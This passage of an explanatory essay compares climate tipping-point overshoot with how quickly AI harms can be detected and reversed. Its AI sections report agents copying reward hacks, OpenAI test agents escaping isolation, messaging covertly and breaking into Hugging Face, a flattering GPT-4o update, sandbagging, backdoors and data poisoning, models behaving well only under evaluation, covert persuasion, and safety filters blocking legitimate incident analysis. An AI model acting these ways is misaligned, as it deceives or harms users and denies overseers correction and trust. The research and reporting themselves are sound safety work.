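where a measures how strongly the driver pushes and κ how strongly the system's own feedback adds to the push. In the borderline case the system drifts at a constant speed v, so x = vs. Putting this into the equation gives v = aR and κv² = c. The parabola is above zero for a time t = 2√(R/c), and eliminating v and c leaves a²κRt² = 4. With the driver held at a distance D below the threshold, the same equation gives a recovery rate of 2a√(κD), so d = 4a²κ, and the borderline is d × R × t² = 16.

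### The monsoon as an example

Ritchie and colleagues tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. In summer the land becomes warmer than the ocean, which draws moist wind inland. The moisture falls as rain and releases heat, which strengthens the wind. Haze can weaken this loop by reflecting sunlight. The driver in the model is the share of sunlight reflected over India. This share is now 0.47, and the modelled monsoon shuts down if it stays above about 0.53.

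For this model d is about 318 per decade squared. An exceedance of 0.02 that lasts 11 years, or 1.1 decades, gives 318 × 0.02 × 1.1² = 7.7, well under 16. Ritchie and colleagues simulated four cases:

| Largest exceedance | Years above the threshold | d × R × t² | Monsoon in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 2.0 | Recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 7.7 | Recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 13.9 | On the border |
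| 0.03 | 13.3 | 16.9 | Shuts down |

The simulated border lies at 13.9, not 16. For an exceedance of 0.027, the law gives a limit of 13.6 years, about a year longer than is safe in the simulation. The second and fourth cases differ by only one percentage point of reflected sunlight and a little over two years, yet the rains return in one and fail permanently in the other. Ritchie and colleagues offer the figures to illustrate the law, not as guidance for India.

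### Where the law stops working

The calculation assumes that the driver changes slowly compared with the system and exceeds the threshold only slightly. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024) analysed larger overshoots in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* and found that the law holds roughly until the exceedance equals the driver's initial distance below the threshold. In the monsoon model that distance is 0.06, so all four cases are within range.

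Beyond that point, the permitted time shrinks faster as the exceedance grows. Doubling the exceedance shortens the permitted time by 29% under the original law, but halves it for a large overshoot in which the driver leaves its starting level only for a limited period. For other shapes of overshoot, the reduction is between these two values. Enache and colleagues conclude that overshoots are less safe than researchers had thought, especially high and brief ones.

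Random disturbances can also tip a system whose driver never reaches the threshold. A run of unusual years can do this, just as a gust of wind can knock the ball over a low rim before the rim has vanished. Every overshoot therefore has some probability of causing tipping, and that probability grows with the time the driver spends near the threshold. The law's first assumption, that the driver changes very slowly, makes this problem worse because slow change gives random disturbances the most time to act.

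Using the law requires knowing both the system's recovery rate and where the threshold is. The recovery rate is easier to find, and Ritchie and colleagues show how to estimate it from ordinary fluctuations. If each measurement closely resembles the one before, the system is recovering slowly. The distance to the threshold usually has to come from a model, and different models give different estimates.

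### The Greenland ice sheet

Greenland is the best case for a long overshoot because its ice responds slowly. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri et al., 2023) simulated the ice sheet with two independent models. In the simulations, the temperature rose until 2100, changed to a new level by 2200, and then stayed there for 100,000 years. The threshold for losing nearly all the ice was 1.7°C of global warming in one model and 2.3°C in the other.

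If warming fell back to 1.5°C or less by 2200, the ice sheet survived in both models, and sea level rose by less than about a metre in the long run. This was true even when warming had peaked at 6°C. The height of the peak hardly affected the final state, because a century or so of extra heat is not long enough to remove much of the ice.

The overshoot law does not apply to peaks like that, because they rise two to four times as far above the threshold as the starting point was below it. The evidence for a safe return therefore comes from the simulations.

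Bochow and colleagues also simulated slower cooling to 0.5°C above the pre-industrial level, and found that the sea rose further. When the cooling took 1,000 years, the sea rose by less than 1.25 metres before the ice grew back. When it took 10,000 years after a very high peak, Greenland's melting raised the sea by at least 5 metres in one model and 7 in the other. The ice eventually returned in those runs, so the overshoot was safe in the mathematical sense, but the sea would have covered many coastal cities for thousands of years.

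The models differ on whether lost ice regrows at higher temperatures. In one, the ice always returned to the size set by the final temperature. In the other, ice lost during a long overshoot did not grow back if the final temperature was within about half a degree of the threshold. A plan that aims to finish just below the threshold therefore depends on the first model being correct.

It seems that Greenland's threshold can be exceeded for a few centuries, but only if people then lower the temperature, and ending emissions is not enough for that. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted warm the planet by 1.65°C. If removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it, bringing warming down from 2.5°C to 1.5°C would require taking about 600 billion tonnes of carbon out of the air, equal to a little over 50 years of emissions at the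 present rate.

Estimates of the threshold differ by more than 1°C. Stokes and colleagues cite recent work that puts the best estimate at 1.5°C, and they suspect that a safe limit for the ice sheets is nearer 1°C or even lower. Sellevold and Vizcaíno (2020), in *Global Warming Threshold and Mechanisms for Accelerated Greenland Ice Sheet Surface Mass Loss*, found in one climate model that Greenland's surface ice loss speeds up at 2.7°C.

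The two ends of the range measure different things. Sellevold and Vizcaíno observed a change while the model was still warming quickly. The lower figures are for the warming that would eventually destroy the ice if it lasted, and an ice sheet can be on course to disappear long before its losses accelerate. The rest of the spread comes from how the models treat snowfall, clouds and the rise of the ground as it loses the weight of the ice. Bochow and colleagues add that if the Arctic keeps warming four times as fast as the world average, the safe range is much smaller than in their simulations.

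### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. The northward flow brings salt, which makes the water dense enough to sink, and the sinking keeps the flow going. Enough fresh water from rain or melting ice could dilute the salt and stop the circulation. Ritchie and colleagues name it as another system that might survive an overshoot because it responds slowly.

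Part of what drives the Atlantic circulation towards its threshold, though, is meltwater from Greenland, which people can't reduce directly. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) extends the overshoot law to cases like this, in which one system tips slowly and pushes a faster one towards its own threshold. The effect on the Atlantic depends on how fast Greenland loses ice, since the ice sheet adds fresh water only while it is shrinking. The flow of meltwater rises, peaks and falls as the ice runs out, which produces an overshoot that ends without human intervention.

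In their simple model Greenland tips at 1.52°C, and the outcome for the circulation depends on how long the collapse of the ice takes:

- If it takes more than about 2,355 years, the meltwater never pushes the circulation past its threshold.
- If it takes between about 2,355 and 1,810 years, the circulation passes its threshold and recovers.
- If it takes less than about 1,810 years, the circulation collapses.

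With the model's standard settings, the ice melts slowly enough for the circulation to stay below its threshold throughout. This is mildly reassuring about Greenland's meltwater, but about little else. The model represents the Atlantic as two boxes of water and leaves out any direct effect of warming on the circulation. It also leaves out the circulation's effect on Greenland's ice, which could slow or speed up the ice loss. Bochow and colleagues note that a weaker circulation would cool Greenland and might stabilize its ice, but would also bring it less snow.

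The position of the Atlantic circulation's threshold is even less certain than Greenland's. Sinet and colleagues model it as an amount of fresh water in abstract units, not as a temperature, so it can't be used to judge how close the real circulation is. The circulation can also change much faster than an ice sheet. Sinet and colleagues consider collapses that take as little as about 50 years, and by the logic of the overshoot law, a collapse that fast would leave far less time for a correction than Greenland does.

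The other example pairs the Atlantic circulation with the Amazon rainforest, which receives less rain in the model when the circulation weakens. The modelled forest adjusts within about a year, while the ocean takes more than a century. The forest's threshold could be exceeded safely only within a narrow range of assumptions about how strongly the circulation affects the rain. When the ocean changed faster, many overshoots that were safe according to the formula ended in the loss of the forest.

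### Speed and the correction window in AI

Nobody has measured a tipping threshold for AI, or how quickly a company or a society recovers from a disturbance that AI causes. Without known values of d and R for AI, the formula can't be used to calculate how many days or years such a threshold could be exceeded. The main dangers of AI may also not involve a fold.

In AI, as in the climate, when a feedback drives events away from a state that people want to keep, a faster feedback leaves less time to correct a mistake. Suppose a company hands most of its programming to AI agents, and its programmers then leave or get out of practice. For a while the company can reverse the decision, because enough people still understand the code to teach others. But each departure makes the next more likely, since the work left for humans becomes duller, and eventually too few remain to teach new programmers.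 If this takes ten years, managers may notice and start hiring again, but if it takes six months, the decision may be irreversible before the first annual review, even though the software has worked well throughout. People disagree about how fast feedbacks would run in much more advanced AI.

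## AI harms that arrive within hours or days

When AI agents damage software or data, the harm can be complete before anyone reads the first alert. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds because a computer carries out a destructive command as quickly as a harmless one. Faults in AI systems can also spread quickly because many copies run on the same model and agents imitate each other. By contrast, a company that hands its programming to AI agents would lose its own expertise over months or years.

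### Shared flaws and imitation

Agents running on one version of a model share the same weights, so a situation that brings out a fault in one will probably bring it out in many, whereas human programmers differ in their bad habits. Sharing weights also makes correction easier, because a developer can correct every copy on its own computers at once by replacing that version.

Faults can also spread to agents that behave well on their own. Companies often run agents in teams that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when one agent in a team cheats. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments (with plans filed in advance) with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests used to check its code was faulty and rejected correct code. The agent could report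 the faulty test or pass it with a trick that its instructions forbade.

Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheating agent in each, and showed every agent the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Across the networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, an increase of about 40% a round.

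An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this gave only partial protection, as 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better. In networks where honest agents posted them, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Results also differed between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

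The experiments probably overstate how easily cheating spreads in ordinary work, since honest code could never pass and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They also measure the spread in rounds, not hours. But no round requires human input, so several could finish before anyone checks on the agents.

In these experiments, the cheating mostly stopped when the agents started afresh. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, a new agent received only the notes of an agent that had seen a cheat accepted. It cheated 39% of the time, compared with a baseline of 32%. These results suggest that the cheating depended mainly on text the agents had just read, which staff could delete. In July 2026, OpenAI deleted text of this kind, but the problem returned within days.

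### The intrusion into Hugging Face

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off, on computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

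| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission; at about this time an OpenAI team notices such access | 0 |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | A second alert; OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | 40 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 42 |
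| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 43 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 46 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | 48 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 51 |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI; it begins to stop the tests | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion | 55 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 56 |

The harm was fast once the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They spent about two and a half days inside, according to the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including the preparations, or one every 22 seconds on average. Most of them failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.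 One person at a keyboard could match that pace for a while, but not day and night.

The number of agents also grew quickly. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found 1,200 agents exchanging messages without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that once one agent had found a way to obtain data, hundreds were using it within hours.

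In the same incident, agents copied private data between 11 and 13 July, and this could not be undone. If the mistake was the faulty isolation that agents first got past on 26 May, OpenAI had at least 46 days to correct it before they copied the data.

Detection took up only part of that time. An OpenAI team noticed the forbidden internet access almost at once, although this counts as detection only if someone on the team had the authority to stop the work. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. By 27 June, however, the responders knew that the hacking test had caused the alert, and they still had 14 days in which they could have stopped the test. From then on the delay was in the response, because the staff on call decided to let the test continue.

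That decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. Agents often look for shortcuts in tests, and staff who stopped every run that set off an alert would get little done. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI responded quickly, taking the affected service offline on 5 July. It later rebuilt the service, which also deleted the messages that agents had left for one another. By 8 July the agents had set up a new way to exchange messages. The research model had been in training while the earlier messages and the internet access were available, so part of the habit was probably in its weights, which deleting the messages did not change.

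Hugging Face seems to have detected and contained the intrusion on the same day. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' activity ended on Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut their network access. Three days later, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dated the detection to "earlier this week". If detection also came on Monday, nearly all of the two and a half days passed before it. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests a warning may have gone unanswered until Monday.

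Hugging Face used AI to sort its alerts and then to analyse the logs in hours instead of the usual days. But safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked much of the work, because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company switched to a model with published weights that it could run itself, and now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

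Hugging Face could block the agents but could not stop them at their source, because it did not know who they belonged to. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. It concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's systems, which had played no part in the break-in.

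On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion a week earlier. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and five days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI had shut down all known work with that family of models by 23 July, but found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

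### Stopping and undoing

A developer that has not published a model's weights can withdraw a faulty version within days. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said this was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

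The rollback was therefore complete about five days after the release began. Detecting the problem took roughly three days and responding took about two. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in trials seemed to like the model, and OpenAI went ahead. As with the alert of 27 June 2026, people noticed a warning sign but judged it too weak a reason to stop.

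OpenAI had kept a copy of the earlier model and could restore it exactly, but it could not reverse what users had done in the meantime. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and some posted exchanges containing praise for bad plans, including a decision to stop taking prescribed medication. Nobody has a list of the decisions people made on such advice, and many of them may not know that the model was faulty.

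In automated trading, exchanges can stop the activity much faster and sometimes undo part of the harm. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a widely traded contract on the S&P 500, a US stock index, lost more than 5% of its value in about four and a half minutes, much of it through automated selling. The exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, according to the joint report of the two US market regulators.

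The exchange could pause trading so quickly because it had already decided when to stop. Its computers detected a dangerous chain of orders and applied the rule without human approval. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, had to judge during the incident whether an alert justified stopping a test. A rule made in advance removes that delay but causes some unnecessary stops. A five-second pause costs traders very little, whereas interrupting a large training run can cost much more, so a developer has more reason to avoid false alarms.

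The pause also covered only one contract. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges for several minutes, and some sold for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those just before the worst of the fall. The cancellations did not cover people who had sold at half the earlier price. The exchanges could cancel trades because they had a complete record of them and the authority to reverse them.

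Hugging Face could undo only some of the harm. It replaced the credentials that the agents had copied, which made the copies useless. Private information can't be made useless this way, because it keeps its value to whoever has a copy. The agents downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Removing the dataset would prevent further downloads but would not delete any copies already made.

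An intrusion can also cause new harm after the agents behind it have been stopped, because other agents can use what they left behind. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, agents running on another OpenAI model found material that the earlier ones had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own services.

### Alert and halt times

After the incident, OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, August 2026). If the activity has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the work.

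In November OpenAI added a time limit for halting research jobs, and a central system now stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI announced this in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the mechanism in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The system acts on the computers that generate the model's output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because those computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If the central system fails, research jobs with the most advanced models also stop.

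At the average pace of the July intrusion, agents would take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, and about 160 in the hour that the August limits allow before a pause. A faster halt helps most when people already know about the problem and are slow to stop it. Two other incidents from 2026 show how much the benefit varies.

The first incident was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute began a hacking exercise on 25 July, and some agents went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), unusual data transfers revealed this on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity about an hour later. Detection may therefore have taken up to three days, depending on when the activity began.

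The second was at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training again reached the internet. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking the alert three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reports. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI met its target for the alert but missed its target for the pause by about two hours.

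| Incident in 2026 | Detection time | From detection to stop | Total | Total if someone had ordered a 35-second halt on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, as seen from OpenAI | 8 days | Up to about 1 day | Up to 9 days | 8 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Up to 3 days | About 1 hour | Up to 73 hours | Up to 72 hours |
| OpenAI training run, September | Up to 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours | About 2.75 hours | About 16 minutes |

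The faster halt would have removed most of the delay in September but almost none of it in the two July cases. It would have changed nothing for Hugging Face, because the agents had finished there six days before the alert. It also would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff who knew about the problem gave no order to stop.

The September case also shows that stopping a run is only part of the response. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it found the cause and added further barriers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient.

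Wider monitoring cut detection from days to minutes. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored internal use and its largest training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with graded results) and all evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July intrusion. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The 30-minute limit for alerts starts only when monitoring detects something, so it does not limit how long a fault can go undetected.

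People outside OpenAI also have to wait for it to disclose incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six more in September, the earliest from the previous October, about 11 months before. OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other companies can take longer, though OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating.

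## AI harms that stay hidden or build up slowly

OpenAI took eight days to detect the intrusion into Hugging Face, although the agents broke into computers and left thousands of records. Other faults leave much less evidence. A fault may do nothing until a particular situation arises (dormant harm), or it may do damage that nobody who could act recognises (unnoticed harm). A dormant fault becomes an unnoticed harm if the situation arises and nobody is watching. Harm can also build up in steps so small that none seems worth correcting on its own.

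### Faults that wait for a trigger

A language model can have a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a feature of the situation such as a phrase in a request. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted such behaviour in language models and then gave the models the standard safety training of the time. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour persisted. In some cases the training even made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but could still behave harmfully.

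The result means that a developer who suspects a dormant fault can't rely on safety training to remove it. It doesn't show how often such faults arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

A developer can also inspect the training data, but this can miss hidden behaviours. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some sets of training examples had little effect on small models alone, but created a hidden, triggered behaviour once the researchers added ordinary examples of a similar kind. An inspector who tested the two sets separately could therefore have passed both. In one harmless demonstration, a model trained only on the first set never answered in German, while a model trained on both did so for 72% of the requests that contained the trigger and none of the others. The effect was smaller in an experiment on harmful answers,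 where the rate under the trigger rose from about 7% to 16%.

Unless someone happens on the trigger or an audit finds traces of the fault in the model, the first sign is the harm. Until the trigger appears, the developer can still withdraw the model before anyone is hurt, so a long lag helps if the developer knows there is something to look for. Publishing the weights permanently removes that option, possibly years before the first harm. Some triggers, such as the start of a new year, would reach every copy at once, leaving no early cases to serve as a warning.

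### Abilities discovered after release

A model may have abilities that its developer doesn't know about. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues, reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The model itself hadn't changed, and customers were already using it. A developer could similarly underestimate a more dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers.

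Developers now test models for dangerous abilities before release. A model could defeat these tests by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify them. It judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

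After training on a single worked example of a test question, the sandbagging models showed their full abilities. Some honest models improved too, so the auditors still could not tell the two groups apart. That failure matters less for safety, since a developer mainly needs to know what a model can do, and can find that out without knowing whether the model was hiding it.

The remedy only works if someone thinks of the right task to test. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it may also work less well on a model that has its own reasons to hide an ability. The experiment used too few models, and only one team of auditors, to give a reliable success rate.

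### Good behaviour under test

A model can pass its tests and still do harm in use, partly because users put it in many more situations than the tests do. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it. In a service with 10 million conversations a day, it appears about 100 times a day.

Each user sees only their own conversations. A model that slightly favours one company's products can give every user a plausible answer, and only someone who compares many answers will see the pattern.

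Taylor and colleagues also cite evidence that leading models can recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. This can happen without a plan to deceive anyone, because training rewards good behaviour in the situations that graders check. A model may learn to behave well in situations that resemble those but not in others.

Researchers plant hidden behaviours in AI models to measure how well auditors find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

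Anthropic ran an easier test on models it had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe how a person worked with an auditing agent to find these models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a newer method, in which the suspect model is trained further, on models from AuditBench.

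| Audit | Had researchers trained the models to conceal the behaviour? | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | No | 3 of 3 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary conversation only | Yes | 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with the best additional tool | Yes | 58.0% of attempts |
| *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* | Yes | 7 of 7 models that passed a screening |

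The 58% covers a wide range of results. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour by reading descriptions of it, but it gave little or no help with models that had learned from examples and then received the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools that only collect its answers. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better.

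The seven successes out of seven also need careful interpretation, because the researchers screened 13 models and left out six that did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough. That is reasonable for testing a new method, but a behaviour that rarely appears is also the most likely to go unnoticed.

Auditors can also report hidden behaviour that doesn't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary model with no planted behaviour. When the model's instructions forbade it to deny having goals, the auditor correctly concluded that it had no hidden behaviour in only 8% of trials. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time. Treutlein and colleagues found no false alarms, but they tested only two models without hidden behaviour.

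False alarms matter a lot if hidden goals are rare. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have one, and that an audit detects 58% of those and wrongly flags half of the other 95. It then raises about 50 alarms, of which 3 are correct. A developer would have good reason to doubt any one of them, much as OpenAI's on-call staff doubted the alert of 27 June. Because people can't tell which alarms to act on, an audit like this does little to detect hidden goals.

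It is also uncertain how far any of these rates apply outside the laboratory. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually plant the behaviours through narrow extra training, and that it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would also help find those that arise naturally.

AI harm can easily become irreversible before anyone notices it. If a company discovers that a model has given it biased hiring advice for two years, it can replace the model in a day, but it can't give the rejected applicants those two years back.

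### Doctors' skills after routine use of AI

The most discussed measurement of a slow AI harm comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. The centres still did some examinations without it, so Budzyń and colleagues could check whether doctors had become worse at working unaided (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

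Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors working without AI assistance found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, less often after an AI tool was introduced. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The comparison covered 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived and 648 from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

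The tool may not be the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

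The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly instead of falling. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since provided some. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres:

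| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. Their design is better than the Polish one because they followed the same doctors until after the tool was gone. But their results are imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies are therefore compatible, and it is still unclear whether the tool causes any loss of skill.

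A more gradual decline would be much harder to detect. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, researchers need about 820 examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For a fall of one percentage point, they need about 31,600 in each period. At the rate of the Polish study, its four centres would take ten years to collect the "before" sample.

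A doctor who has lost some skill can probably regain it with practice, so the point of no return for a whole profession is likely far off. It would come when too few people remain to teach the skill, as with the company whose programmers leave.

### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

A small influence repeated every day does not necessarily add up to a large one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation with an AI.

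Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

The covert chatbot could make its arguments only when the subject came up, so many participants may have rarely seen them. This makes the experiment closer to everyday use than one in which people sit down to be persuaded. But it covered only one policy, and it can't rule out a larger effect from a chatbot that raises the subject itself.

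The effect over several years would depend on how quickly opinions drift back. In another study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI initially moved opinion by 12.9 points. When they contacted the participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points of that shift remained.

Before treating a small, repeated harm as a large future one, people need to know how long the effect of each step lasts. Suppose a covert chatbot shifts opinion by one point every eight weeks. If nothing fades, opinion has moved by 6.5 points after a year. If half of any shift fades every eight weeks, the total never exceeds 2 points. Similarly, under steady emissions, methane levels off while carbon dioxide continues to build up.

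Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. This supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because nobody would notice a shift of a point or two in public opinion without a comparison group.

### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and most governments depend heavily on taxing their citizens.

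If AI does most of the work and a government lives on taxes from AI companies, it has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

Each step toward relying on AI makes sense to whoever takes it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, and people stop training for jobs they expect AI to do. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, if the government supports people who have lost their wages, it gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

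This harm would be hard to detect because the economy might grow quickly throughout. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They acknowledge that there is no external reference point for measuring how well many societal systems serve people.

They also think the loss could become effectively irreversible, because people would be losing the power they need to correct the mistake, whether through votes that count or work they can threaten to withhold. On this argument, the point of no return could pass while most people are still living comfortably.

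Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedbacks that make matters worse but none that would slow the process. It also describes a society that moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so they may organise against AI long before it has replaced most workers. The likely result is conflict, with reversals and different outcomes in different countries.

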